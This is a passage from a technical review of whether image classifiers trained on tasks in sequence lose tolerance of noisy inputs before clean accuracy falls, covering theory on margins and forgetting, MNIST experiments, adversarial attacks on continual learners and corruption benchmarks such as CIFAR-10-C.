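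The two causes of fragility also differ in their effect on clean images. The noisy error after ten tasks would be 8.3% whether later tasks changed only the margins or only the gradient. If they changed only the margins, that figure would include the 4.8% that the network gets wrong without noise. If they changed only the gradient, the network would make no errors on clean images.

Real training breaks both main assumptions of this model, including the assumption that changes from successive tasks are independent. Independent changes partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of tasks. If every later task instead lowered the margin by 0.8, five tasks would erase it, and the network would no longer answer correctly even on the clean input. Replay, or a penalty that pulls weights back towards their old values, keeps the total smaller than independent changes would,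 because later changes undo some of the earlier ones.

The network is also not linear. At $s = 0.2$, the noise on a whole MNIST image has a length of about 5.6 ($0.2 \times \sqrt{784}$), which may be far enough for the gradient to change between the clean image and the noisy one. Han and colleagues proved, for a simple curved boundary, that the formula's possible error grows with noise strength and curvature.

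The model therefore shows that accuracy on noisy inputs can fall well before accuracy on clean inputs does, but it cannot predict how quickly this happens in a real network.

### Why the changes are not random

New tasks change a network's weights in ways that do far more harm to old tasks than random changes would. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, call this adversarial alignment. The name refers to changes in the weights, not to adversarial perturbations of images. They write the increase in the old task's loss as approximately

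$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2\,c,$$

where $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$ is the size of the change in the weights and $c$ is the average curvature of the old task's loss. The factor $\alpha$ measures how closely the change follows the most sensitive directions, and equals 1 for a random change.

In their experiments, $\alpha$ was around 1,000, and nearly 10% of the change fell along the most sensitive 0.06% of directions. This happened on CIFAR-100 photographs and on randomly rotated MNIST, and even when the old task was to classify photographs and the new one was to judge the sentiment of sentences. Similarity between the tasks therefore cannot fully explain it.

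Peng and colleagues attribute the effect to the weights learned on the old task. Training with a standard penalty on large weights produces layers that pass on only a few directions strongly, and the old task's loss is most sensitive to weight changes along those directions. When the network learns a new task, its training signal passes through the same layers, which confine the weight changes to much the same directions. A one-layer network shows little of this alignment because it has no other layers to confine the changes. The alignment appears with two layers and grows with depth.

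The proof covers only linear networks and the first training step of a second task, with data made by randomly rotating the first task's data. In experiments beyond this setting, Peng and colleagues combined an existing method with one that blocks some of the harmful directions, and average forgetting over 20 CIFAR-100 tasks fell from 10.7 to 0.9 percentage points.

These results all concern forgetting. Peng and colleagues did not add noise to the images, and their theory does not cover the input gradient. The theory does suggest that the random changes in the illustration above are too mild, at least for the margins of an unprotected network.

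Overlap between internal features is another reason to doubt independence. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) used replay to train a network on artificial tasks built from known features. The network had too few internal dimensions to keep all the features separate. Overlap dipped at the start of each task but rose over the whole sequence. Features with a weak internal signal and a lot of overlap faded the most, while strong ones survived despite overlapping. When old and new features share a direction, several later tasks can disturb the same old feature, and their effects need not cancel. This study also measured forgetting without adding noise at test time.

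### Limits on how far an old task can drift

Other theorems give upper limits on the damage. Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *STABLE*, consider classifiers that compare an image's internal representation with a description of each class, such as the average representation of its training images. They assume that, close to the old weights, a weight change of size $\rho$ changes any class score by at most $C\rho$. The correct class can then lose at most $C\rho$ and a rival can gain at most $C\rho$, so

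$$\text{loss of margin} \le 2C\rho.$$

Li and colleagues use this result to study forgetting. But their assumption applies to every input, so the same limit holds for a noisy image. Suppose that later training can take at most 1.6 off any margin. A clean image with a margin of 4 is safe. In the opening example, however, the margins of its noisy copies are spread around 4 with a standard deviation of 1.6, and 6.7% of them start below 1.6. The noisy error could therefore rise from 0.6% to as much as 6.7% without a single clean error. (The 11.5% in that example is higher because the steeper gradient takes more than 1.6 off the margins of some noisy copies.)

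The limit is useful only if the weights stay close to their old values. Li and colleagues built a training method on it called STABLE, which pulls the weights more strongly towards their old values whenever they drift beyond a set distance. They tested it by training a small add-on to a frozen image network on 100 two-class tasks. Final accuracy was 73.1% with STABLE, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary optimiser and 79.9% for joint training. Across these experiments, a drift measure based on the theorem had a rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 with forgetting.

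Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, bound how far a network's outputs on an old task can move, in terms of the network's shape and the number of later tasks. In simplified form, the limit is proportional to

$$n \cdot L\,2^L \cdot W^{-\beta} \cdot \prod_{l} \lVert A_l \rVert,$$

where $n$ is the number of later tasks, $L$ the number of layers, $W$ the number of units per layer and $\lVert A_l \rVert$ the size of layer $l$'s weight matrix. The exponent $\beta$ comes from an assumption that wider networks move less, relative to their size, when they learn a new task. Guha and Lakshman did not prove this assumption, but they checked it by experiment and found $\beta \approx 0.31$ for rotated MNIST and 0.12 for rotated Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images.

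With these exponents and the other factors held fixed, halving the limit would take a network about nine times as wide on rotated MNIST and more than 300 times as wide on Fashion-MNIST. Experiments with up to 65,536 units per layer also showed diminishing returns from added width. Adding layers raises the limit, and going from three layers to four multiplies the factor $L\,2^L$ by 2.7.

The limit grows in proportion to the number of tasks, not its square root, because it covers the worst case, in which every task moves the outputs in the same direction. Actual drift may be much smaller. The theorem and experiments concern only forgetting. The formula's one link to noise is the product of the layers' sizes, which also helps limit the network's Lipschitz constant and so how much noise can change its output. Some methods penalise that constant directly.

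### Noise in the training data

The training images themselves can contain noise, and two theories connect this noise with forgetting. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (Ding, Xu and Ji, 2026) models every input as a signal part and a noise part. The signal lies along a direction specific to the task and reveals the label. The noise is a random vector unrelated to the label. A network can fit its training examples either by learning the signal or by memorising each example's noise, but only the signal helps on new examples.

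Ding and colleagues analyse a network with one hidden layer under full replay, which means that at every stage it trains on all the data from all tasks so far. They prove that the network can still forget old tasks. Each training step averages over all $m$ tasks, so an old task's share of the step shrinks to $1/m$, while every new task adds more noise to memorise. If the later tasks' signals are mostly unrelated to the old task's signal, the accumulated noise can outweigh the old signal. The network's error on the old task then rises from almost zero to almost 50%, about what random guessing would give.

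Related tasks have the opposite effect because their signals point in similar directions to the old one and reinforce it. The network can even master a task that it failed to learn at first. In simulations with three tasks, the network learned the first task and then forgot it when the signals were weak and almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.01), but correlations of 0.3 and 0.7 reduced the forgetting. Putting the tasks with the strongest signals first also helped when tasks were related.

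This result is about forgetting rather than noise robustness, because its test inputs are as noisy as its training inputs and the theory has no way to vary the test noise separately. The theory also assumes far fewer training examples than input dimensions. A split-MNIST task has many more training images than each image has pixels, so the theorem may not apply to MNIST at all. Replay did protect clean accuracy on MNIST in the comparison by van de Ven and colleagues.

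Schmid and Murray (2025), in *Dynamics of Supervised and Reinforcement Learning in the Non-Linear Perceptron*, study a much simpler network with a single layer and one output. It learns to tell which of two round Gaussian clouds, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, an input came from. For each new task, the clouds lie along a different direction. Schmid and Murray trained the network on one task until its weights were 80% aligned with $\mu$, then moved on to others. In simulations, the network retained only a few tasks at a time. What it had learned about the first task faded exponentially with the number of later tasks, and faded faster when the inputs were noisier.

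More noise also made learning faster under ordinary supervised training, so a network that learned quickly also forgot quickly. Schmid and Murray checked their equations on MNIST images of 0s and 1s, but only for learning a single task. Their simulations of forgetting used artificial data.

Their study varies the noise in the data, not noise added only at test time. In this network, however, an exact error formula closely connects the two. If $\mu$ has length 1 and $a$ is the alignment between the weights and $\mu$, the error rate at noise level $s$ is $\Phi(-a/s)$. At $s = 0.4$, it is 2.3% for an alignment of 0.8 and 15.9% for an alignment of 0.4. The network correctly classifies a noise-free input at the centre of a cloud whenever the alignment is above zero, so partial forgetting would appear only under noise.

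### What sequential training does to margins

Joint training can find weights that give every task a good margin. Sequential training fits only the current task, so it can end with weights that classify everything correctly but with smaller margins, so less noise is enough to cause an error. The theory is clearest for linear classifiers.

In *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023) train a linear classifier fully on each task, with a very weak penalty for moving away from the previous weights. They assume that one set of weights can solve all the tasks. They prove that, apart from an overall scale, the weights move the shortest possible distance to a point where every example of the new task has a margin of at least 1. Examples from earlier tasks place no constraints on that point.

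If the weights end up giving every task a margin of at least 1, their length is at most twice that of the best joint solution. The input gradient of a linear classifier has the same length as its weights, so the ratio of margin to gradient for the most vulnerable example may be as low as half its value after joint training. If it takes noise of 2.5 standard deviations to cause an error after joint training, 1.25 might be enough after sequential training. By the error formula, the error rate would then be 10.6% instead of 0.6%, with perfect accuracy on clean training examples in both cases. This is the worst case under the theorem, and typical sequences may do much better.

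A small example from *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (2025) makes the effect concrete. Each of two tasks has two examples with three numbers each, all with the same label. Task 1 consists of (1, 1, 0) and (1, −2, 1), and task 2 of (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, −2). Moving the weights by the shortest distance, as described above, gives these results for the example (1, −2, 1) from task 1, with the error formula applied at $s = 0.4$:

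| | Weights | Margin | Length of weights | Noisy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | (10/11, 1/11, 3/11) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.4% |
| After task 2 | (1, 2/11, 1/11) | 0.73 | 1.02 | 3.7% |
| Joint solution | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.6% |

The classifier's answer on the clean input never changes, but its error rate under noise becomes more than eight times as large. The noisy error on task 1's other example falls slightly, and the average over the two rises from 0.4% to 2.0%. Joint training keeps this average at 0.6%, so having two tasks in one classifier accounts for little of the increase. The error rates are exact because the classifier is linear.

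If the network keeps returning to the two tasks, weights trained with the weak penalty can settle on a solution different from the joint one, whereas the direction of weights trained with sequential gradient descent approaches the joint solution. This convergence is not guaranteed when every task is new. Evron and colleagues constructed sequences of tasks that a single classifier could solve together, but on which forgetting appears to grow towards the theoretical maximum as tasks are added.

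In *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026) extend the shortest-distance result to deep networks, including standard ones without bias terms, but with weaker guarantees. Even a model with four parameters can suffer catastrophic forgetting over two tasks, and steady progress towards a joint solution is certain only if the network starts close enough to one. The halved ratio does not carry over, because the size of a deep network's input gradient is not simply the length of its weights. Like Evron and colleagues, they study forgetting without separately added noise, but both groups measure it through margins, so they detect damage before any answer changes.

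### Why results on joint training do not carry over

Some research suggests that learning more tasks makes a network more robust, which seems to contradict the argument above. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained networks to do several tasks on the same image at once, such as labelling the objects in a street scene and estimating their distance. To disrupt all the tasks, an attacker has to find one small change to the image that harms each of them. The tasks' gradients usually point in different directions, so they partly cancel.

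Mao and colleagues measure vulnerability by the gradient of the average loss over $M$ tasks. If the tasks' gradients are independent and average to zero, the typical length of this combined gradient is proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$, so vulnerability with four tasks is half that with one. Correlation between the tasks makes this reduction smaller. With ten tasks, vulnerability falls to 32% of its single-task value if the gradients are independent, but only to 74% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5.

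This theorem does not guarantee robustness on any single task. The average gradient shrinks because the tasks' gradients cancel one another, but each task's own gradient can be as large as before. On split-MNIST, for example, the network must classify a noisy image of a 0 correctly, and it does not help that the same noise would affect another task differently.

Mao and colleagues also found benefits for single tasks, but by experiment. They trained 110 networks on pairs of tasks and attacked one task in each. In 90 of them, the attacked task held up better than in a network trained on it alone, and the average relative improvement across all 110 was about 10%. The gains were modest compared with the damage from the attacks. On street scenes, a strong attack cut the single-task network's segmentation score from 48.6 to 10.2, and multitask training recovered about 1.2 points.

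Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, re-examined the claim that adding tasks makes a network more robust. They found that adding tasks blindly gives a false sense of robustness, and that which task is added matters more than how many are added.

Even if joint training reliably helped, the benefit would not necessarily extend to sequential training that does nothing to protect old tasks, because the network can improve on the new task at the expense of the old ones. The theorem assumes that the gradients average to zero because the network has finished training on all its tasks together. The old tasks no longer meet that condition once training has moved on.

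Another result in favour of more tasks concerns noise in the weights. Daras, Gkalitsiou and colleagues (2022), in *Multitasking Models are Robust to Structural Failure*, study linear networks in which several tasks share one internal representation that is too small to fit them all perfectly. They prove that if the tasks are random and unrelated, each added task lowers the average squared error once the noise in the weights is strong enough. Closely overlapping tasks bring no such benefit. Different tasks help because a compromise between many of them produces smaller outputs, which leave less for the noise to amplify. Experiments with up to ten tasks, including some based on MNIST, showed the same pattern.

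A small example from the paper shows why this does not protect a classifier from noisy inputs. The tasks correspond to the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the network must represent them all with a single direction. The best compromise is (1/2, 1/2, 0) for the first two tasks and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for all three. The third task shortens the vector from 0.71 to 0.58, which reduces the effect of noise. But if the sign of the output decides the class, the margin on the input (1, 0, 0) falls even more, from 0.50 to 0.33. By the error formula, input noise at $s = 0.4$ would then cause errors 7.4% of the time instead of 3.9%. Smaller outputs help when performance is measured by squared error, but a classifier's errors depend on the ratio of margin to gradient.

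Training on the tasks in sequence removes even the compromise. If the same network learns the first two tasks and then trains only on the third, its single direction becomes (0, 0, 1). Its output for (1, 0, 0) is then zero, so it fails the first task with or without noise.

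## Experiments on split-MNIST and permuted-MNIST

In theory, noisy accuracy on an old task can fall well before clean accuracy does. A direct test would train a network on MNIST tasks in sequence, add noise to the test images after every task, and report accuracy for each combination of noise level and number of tasks. A literature search, though not an exhaustive one, found no study that did this. The closest experiments tested noise and task sequences on separate networks, put the noise in the training images, or tested only after the last task. (Two others tested remedies and come up in later sections: one looked for the best level of training noise on rotated and permuted MNIST, and one used hypernetworks with interval bounds.)

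Computing time is unlikely to be the reason. With 100 permuted tasks, there are 5,050 pairs of a training stage and a task learned by that stage. Evaluating each pair on clean images and at five noise levels takes 30,300 tests of 10,000 images each. A small fully connected network can classify those 303 million images in minutes on a modern graphics processor.

### Noise and task sequences on separate networks

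Some researchers who design brain-like hardware test both noise tolerance and continual learning, because brains are good at both. They often use spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses instead of continuous values. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Bio-realistic and versatile artificial dendrites made of anti-ambipolar transistors*, simulated three such networks. One was conventional, and in the other two, each neuron's input first passed through a model of a dendrite, the branch on which a biological neuron receives signals. In one of these, the dendrite's response rose steadily with its input. In the other, the response was bell-shaped, strongest for medium inputs.

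To test robustness to noise, Yang and colleagues trained networks with 512 hidden units on clean digits from an event-based version of MNIST, then added salt-and-pepper noise to 1,000 test samples. At every noise level, the network with the bell-shaped response was the most accurate and the conventional network was the least accurate. They suggest this is probably because the bell shape filters out noise that makes a neuron too active or not active enough.

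For the continual learning test, they trained different networks, with 1,024 hidden units, on 50 permuted-MNIST tasks without noise. The bell-shaped response again performed best once the networks had learned more than 15 tasks. Each task used its own random 3% of the connections, and switching on the same 3% at test time in effect gave the network the task's identity. Using a random subset for each task reduces interference but doesn't remove it, since if the choices were independent, the 49 later tasks would retrain about 78% of the first task's connections at least once.

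Success in both tests does not show that the bell-shaped response stays tolerant to noise as tasks accumulate. For example, later training could shift a neuron's usual input away from the peak of the bell, and the response would then suppress the signal along with the noise.

Huang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible and Scalable Deep Dendritic Spiking Neural Networks with Multiple Nonlinear Branching*, also ran the two tests separately. They gave each neuron several dendritic branches. In the noise test, they trained networks on Fashion-MNIST as a single task and added Gaussian noise at several strengths. When trained on clean images, the branched networks were more accurate than a conventional spiking network at every strength.

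In their continual learning test, again with 50 permuted tasks, one method assigned each task to a single branch and was given the task's identity at test time. Accuracy on old tasks did not fall with 50 branches, one per task, but it did fall with five branches, each shared by ten tasks. If later training leaves all of an old task's weights unchanged, the network's outputs for that task's noisy images cannot change either, so full separation would keep the added drop from noise at zero. Testing the five-branch network with noise would be more informative, because its tasks overwrite one another.

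*Neuromemrisitive Architecture of HTM with On-Device Learning and Neurogenesis* (2018) presents a chip design based on hierarchical temporal memory, a theory of the cortex. The system trained on clean MNIST and then classified test images with up to 10% of their pixels flipped at random. With 10% of pixels flipped, a simple classifier's accuracy fell to 37.7%. Accuracy declined more gradually when an extra stage first converted each image into a sparse pattern, with few units active.

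The second experiment interrupted training on digits with random sparse patterns, rather like a meaningless second task. Accuracy recovered quickly once the patterns stopped. The paper attributes this to sparsity, which makes training on noise less likely to alter the connections that matter for digits. But this experiment measured recovery from noise during training, and the first measured noise tolerance on a single task, so neither tested how noise tolerance changes as the number of tasks grows.

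### Noise in the training images

*Thalamo-cortical spiking model of incremental learning combining perception, context and NREM-sleep* (Golosio, De Luca and colleagues, 2021) describes a simplified model of the cortex and the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. On MNIST digits, the model's clean accuracy was 65.7% after one training example of each digit and 91.1% after 20, averaged over 20 trials with 500 test images each. It was about as accurate as nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by finding the most similar training examples.

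Golosio and colleagues then added salt-and-pepper noise with a density of 0.2, which affects about 157 of an image's 784 pixels. The model was more accurate than the nearest-neighbour classifiers on these images, although the paper shows the noisy accuracies only as curves. The training images were noisy too, so the model could learn what noisy digits look like. A model trained on clean digits might do much worse at the same density.

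This training added examples over time, not tasks. Every batch contained one example of each of the ten digits, so the model never had to remember a digit that had stopped appearing. Golosio and colleagues say that catastrophic forgetting is beyond the aims of their paper. They also found that a sleep-like phase improved accuracy, but the noise in that experiment affected the teaching signal that accompanied each training image, not the pixels.

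A more recent spiking network, from Bazhenov, Grubas and Putkaradze's *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026), does learn the digits in stages. Each digit had its own pathway through the hidden layers, with no connections between pathways. The network learned the lower digits first, then the higher ones, with the dividing point varied between runs. During the second stage, it rehearsed the old digits using synthetic images, each made by averaging all the training images of one digit and adding Gaussian noise.

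Bazhenov and colleagues report that separating the pathways protects against forgetting. The noise they add varies rehearsal images that would otherwise be identical, but it complicates any later test of noise tolerance. The network trains on noisy versions of the old digits but not the new ones, so it might recognise the old digits better under noise for that reason alone. The experiment has only two stages, so it provides little evidence about how robustness changes as the number of tasks grows.

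Outside MNIST, *Continual learning for rotating machinery fault diagnosis* (2025) comes closer to varying noise within a sequence. It compares three levels of corruption while a network learns to detect machine faults under a series of operating conditions. Average accuracy was 87.67% with mild corruption, 87.51% with moderate and 86.35% with severe, where 40% of the examples had a noise rate of 30%. Moderate corruption also caused less forgetting than mild corruption. The paper describes the corruption as data augmentation, which suggests the network trained on it, so the small differences do not show how a network trained on clean data would perform on noisy inputs.

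### Clean accuracy over 100 tasks

A fall in noisy accuracy over a long task sequence is hard to interpret without the fall in clean accuracy. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020) summarises the best-known figures for 100 permuted-MNIST tasks, which come from Masse and colleagues. Masse and colleagues introduced context-dependent gating, which switches off a different random set of units for each task and so requires the task's identity at test time. They also tested synaptic intelligence (SI) and online EWC, a more efficient version of elastic weight consolidation that keeps one running estimate of each weight's importance.

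The ten-task figures below, for comparison, are from *Dynamic Continual Learning* (2025). All are average clean accuracies over the tasks learned.

| Method | Tasks | Clean accuracy | Task named at test time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 10 | 96.2% | Yes |
| SI | 10 | 93.9% | Yes |
| SI | 100 | about 82% | No |
| Online EWC | 100 | about 70% | No |
| Gating alone | 100 | about 61% | Yes |
| Gating with SI | 100 | about 95% | Yes |

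Comparisons across the table are rough because the studies used different networks. For SI without the task identity provided, the 95.3% that van de Ven and Tolias measured after ten tasks is a better starting point, and it implies a loss of about 13 points by the hundredth task. If such a network's average accuracy on noisy inputs fell by 20 points over the same period, forgetting would account for about two thirds of the fall.

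Averages over all tasks include the ones the network has just learned, so accuracy on the first few tasks may be well below 82%. A noise study should track accuracy on each of those early tasks separately.

Gating with SI is the most promising combination for such a study, because its high accuracy on clean inputs leaves plenty of room to see an effect of noise. Huang and colleagues point out that gating switches off most units, leaving a smaller network for each task. The single-task control should therefore have the same share of its units switched off. Otherwise, an effect of network size could be mistaken for an effect of sequential training.

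Results after ten tasks can be a poor guide to results after 100. Van de Ven and colleagues (2020) found that standard generative replay, in which a second network produces the old examples, was more accurate than SI for the first ten tasks, but its accuracy fell rapidly after about 15. Their modified version, which replays internal representations instead of images, was still more accurate than SI after 100 tasks, without being given the task's identity. Adding SI to it improved accuracy further.

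Bayesian networks have gone further still. Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, trained a network with only 50 hidden units on 200 permuted tasks. Their method, MESU, stores a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every weight and updates the mean by

$$\Delta\mu = -\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{C}}{\partial \mu} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N\sigma_0^2}\,(\mu_0-\mu).$$

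Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the loss on the current data, $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the values assumed before any training, and $N$ sets how much recent data the network is meant to retain. The first term makes large changes only to weights with high uncertainty, which protects well-established ones. The second gradually pulls each weight back towards its assumed starting value, so that the network forgets old tasks and has room to learn new ones.

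On the recent tasks within this memory window, MESU had 91.4% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for online EWC and 87.0% for SI. A related Bayesian method without built-in forgetting became so rigid that it reached only about 70% accuracy on new tasks. Because MESU is designed to forget older tasks, a test of its noise tolerance would have to use tasks inside the window.

After the 200 tasks, Bonnet and colleagues tested MESU on pictures of clothing, but not on noisy digits. The network's uncertainty separated the clothing from the last permuted task better than that of the other methods. This shows that MESU can recognise unfamiliar images, but not that it can classify noisy digits correctly. It may well do that too, since training with randomly drawn weights disturbs the hidden units in somewhat the same way as noisy pixels do.

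### Attacks on continual learners

The broadest robustness test of the standard methods on MNIST used adversarial perturbations. Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks in all three test settings, with 20 random seeds per experiment, and attacked them in three ways.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in a single step. To make the network give a chosen wrong answer, it computes

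$$x^{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y_{\text{target}})\big),$$

where $J$ is the loss for the target answer. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change within a limit. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) searches for a small change that causes an error. Khan and colleagues ran each attack in a targeted form, which aims for a particular wrong answer, and an untargeted form, which accepts any error.

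Here are the domain-incremental results (accuracy in percent). XdG is context-dependent gating.

| Method | Clean | FGSM, untargeted | FGSM, targeted | PGD, untargeted | PGD, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 78.6 | 0.0 | 19.1 | 4.4 | 34.4 |
| Online EWC | 78.2 | 0.0 | 19.1 | 4.7 | 34.8 |
| SI | 66.3 | 0.1 | 18.9 | 16.4 | 46.4 |
| XdG | 67.0 | 0.3 | 18.8 | 11.5 | 40.4 |
| LwF | 73.6 | 0.0 | 18.3 | 3.0 | 32.6 |
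| Generative replay | 96.3 | 1.0 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 30.7 |
| Generative replay with distillation | 96.4 | 0.9 | 14.0 | 9.9 | 29.2 |

Generative replay was far more accurate than the other methods on clean images, but untargeted FGSM reduced its accuracy to about 1% too. Clean accuracy was also a poor predictor of the results under PGD. SI had the lowest clean accuracy but kept about a quarter of it, while EWC kept only 6% of its own.

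In the class-incremental setting, Khan and colleagues tested iCaRL, a method that stores the examples closest to each class's average. It learned two digits first and then one at a time. Its accuracy was 90.4% on clean inputs. Untargeted FGSM, PGD and CW attacks reduced this to 0.5%, 3.7% and 0.1%, respectively, and targeted versions reduced it to 8.8%, 27.8% and 10.0%.

The paper's captions call all the attacked figures "reductions" in accuracy, but for these two settings they make sense only as the accuracy that remained. A reduction of 0.0 points would mean that FGSM had no effect on EWC, which contradicts the paper's conclusion. The targeted results fit this reading too. A network tricked into giving the same answer for every image would be right about 10% of the time with ten digits, which matches iCaRL under CW. With five possible answers it would be right 20% of the time, close to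 most of the FGSM results above. (The paper says in one place that the domain-incremental test used permuted-MNIST and in another that it used two tasks of five digits. The 20% pattern favours the second.)

The task-incremental figures are harder to interpret. These are for untargeted attacks, as printed:

| Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 98.5 | 23.6 | 63.1 | 98.5 |
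| Online EWC | 98.2 | 18.9 | 59.3 | 98.6 |
| SI | 87.8 | 23.2 | 62.8 | 87.8 |
| XdG | 84.7 | 32.3 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| LwF | 99.4 | 14.0 | 70.5 | 99.4 |
| Generative replay | 99.5 | 53.3 | 81.1 | 99.5 |
| Generative replay with distillation | 99.5 | 22.5 | 65.1 | 99.5 |

If the table's figures under attack are remaining accuracies, CW had no effect. If they are reductions in accuracy, CW eliminated nearly every correct answer and the attacks rank in the expected order, with FGSM the weakest, but online EWC would have lost slightly more accuracy than it had. EWC's accuracy under FGSM is either 23.6% or 74.9%, depending on the reading, so the table cannot be used to compare this setting with the others.

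Khan and colleagues calculated these averages only after the last task. They report that older tasks were more vulnerable than recent ones, as the theory of shrinking margins would predict. But comparing old and new tasks at the end of training does not show how any one task's vulnerability changed. The old tasks may have been harder from the start, and forgetting alone would lower their accuracy under attack. Ordinary networks are also vulnerable to these attacks, and the tables include no jointly trained network for comparison.

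The results are even weaker evidence about robustness to random noise. Khan and colleagues do not give the size of the perturbations, and FGSM is much more damaging than noise of the same size because it pushes every pixel in the harmful direction. For a nearly linear network in which all 784 pixels matter equally, FGSM changes the margin 28 times as much as Gaussian noise with $\sigma = \varepsilon$ typically does. A network that fails completely under FGSM could therefore still classify noisy digits well.

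### What small grey digits and fully connected networks can show

Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, so rounding them to black or white removes weak Gaussian noise and small adversarial perturbations. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) also describes this trick. With a threshold halfway between black and white, noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ flips about 5 of the 784 pixels. Doubling $\sigma$ to 0.4 flips about 83, roughly the same 10% that reduced the simple classifier's accuracy to 37.7% in the hardware study. An experiment on MNIST could therefore find almost no effect at one noise level and a large drop in accuracy at twice that level.

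Thresholding could also hide damage done by training on later tasks. It is useful for every MNIST task, so training on new digits or permutations may preserve it while other features learned for the old task weaken. In photographs, intermediate shades carry information, so a network would lose more by discarding them than it does on MNIST.

Permuted-MNIST is also an unrealistically easy case for continual learning, a criticism that *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) repeats. Noise tolerance on old tasks that survived 100 permutations might still be lost when tasks resemble one another. A clear loss on permuted-MNIST would be stronger evidence than survival, because the conditions are favourable.

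Researchers can test more similar tasks by shuffling only part of each digit image, but they need to choose the amount of shuffling carefully. *The Importance of Being Lazy* shuffles a central square and defines similarity as the share of pixels left in place. At a similarity of 0.5, the square measures about 20×20 pixels, roughly the area an MNIST digit occupies. The pixels left in place are then mostly blank border, so a similarity of 0.5 greatly overstates how much the tasks have in common.

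Fully connected networks also handle noise differently from convolutional networks. Averaging a 3×3 block of pixels cuts independent noise to a third of its strength, and a convolutional network can learn one such filter and apply it across the whole image. A fully connected network has to learn the averaging separately at each position. The size of its accuracy drop under noise is therefore a poor guide to how a convolutional network would perform on photographs, but experiments on fully connected networks can still show whether the drop grows as tasks accumulate.

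## Tests with corrupted photographs

Rounding each pixel to black or white removes weak noise from MNIST images, but this doesn't work for photographs. At least six studies have tested class-incremental learners on ready-made sets of corrupted photographs. Two of them plotted accuracy on corrupted images after every task, but neither reports whether the noise drop (which in this section covers every kind of corruption) grew. Pretrained image models provide clearer evidence, because one further stage of training can destroy much of their tolerance of corruption.

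### The corruption benchmarks

CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C contain altered copies of standard test photographs. The two CIFAR sets each start from 10,000 images of 32×32 pixels, in 10 or 100 classes. ImageNet-C starts from the 50,000 larger photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which has 1,000 classes. The corruptions are the 15 that Hendrycks and Dietterich assembled, each at five severities. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) lists them under four headings:

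- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Some studies count 19 corruptions because CIFAR-10-C has four more for validation, as *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) explains.

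The benchmarks are meant to test how a network copes with corruptions it has not seen, so the rule is not to train on them. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) report that a model whose training had included changes of brightness and contrast scored 66.5% on ImageNet-C, while a model with far more training data and slightly higher accuracy on clean images scored 63.0%. They attribute the difference to the overlap between the training changes and the test.

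An average over all 15 corruptions is a poor measure of robustness to noise, because only three of them are noise. A method that gained 2.5 points on each of the other twelve would raise the average by 2 points even if it didn't help against noise at all. Noise also tends to be the hardest type of corruption. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) sorts the corruptions into three groups by a network's accuracy, and puts Gaussian and shot noise in the hardest group on both CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. Impulse noise is in the hardest group on CIFAR-10-C but the easiest on CIFAR-100-C, so difficulty also depends on the network and the dataset.

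### Accuracy after every task

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to this report's question in *Semi-parametric Memory Consolidation*. They trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on clean photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, split into ten tasks of ten classes each. After every task, they tested the network on corrupted photographs.

BrainCL is a form of replay that stores compressed codes instead of photographs. A small network for each task reconstructs the photographs from the codes. When a new task arrives, only the classifier at the end of the main network trains at first. The whole network then trains on reconstructed photographs from all the tasks so far.

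The methods had the following accuracies (in percent) on clean photographs. DER here means dynamically expandable representation, which combines replay with an extra feature network for each task.

| Method | Average over the ten stages | After the last task |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 26.3 | 9.2 |
| EWC | 28.3 | 10.9 |
| Replay | 49.4 | 39.6 |
| iCaRL | 61.4 | 48.2 |
| DER | 71.3 | 63.5 |
| BrainCL | 78.7 | 74.2 |
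| Joint training | 84.2 | 82.9 |

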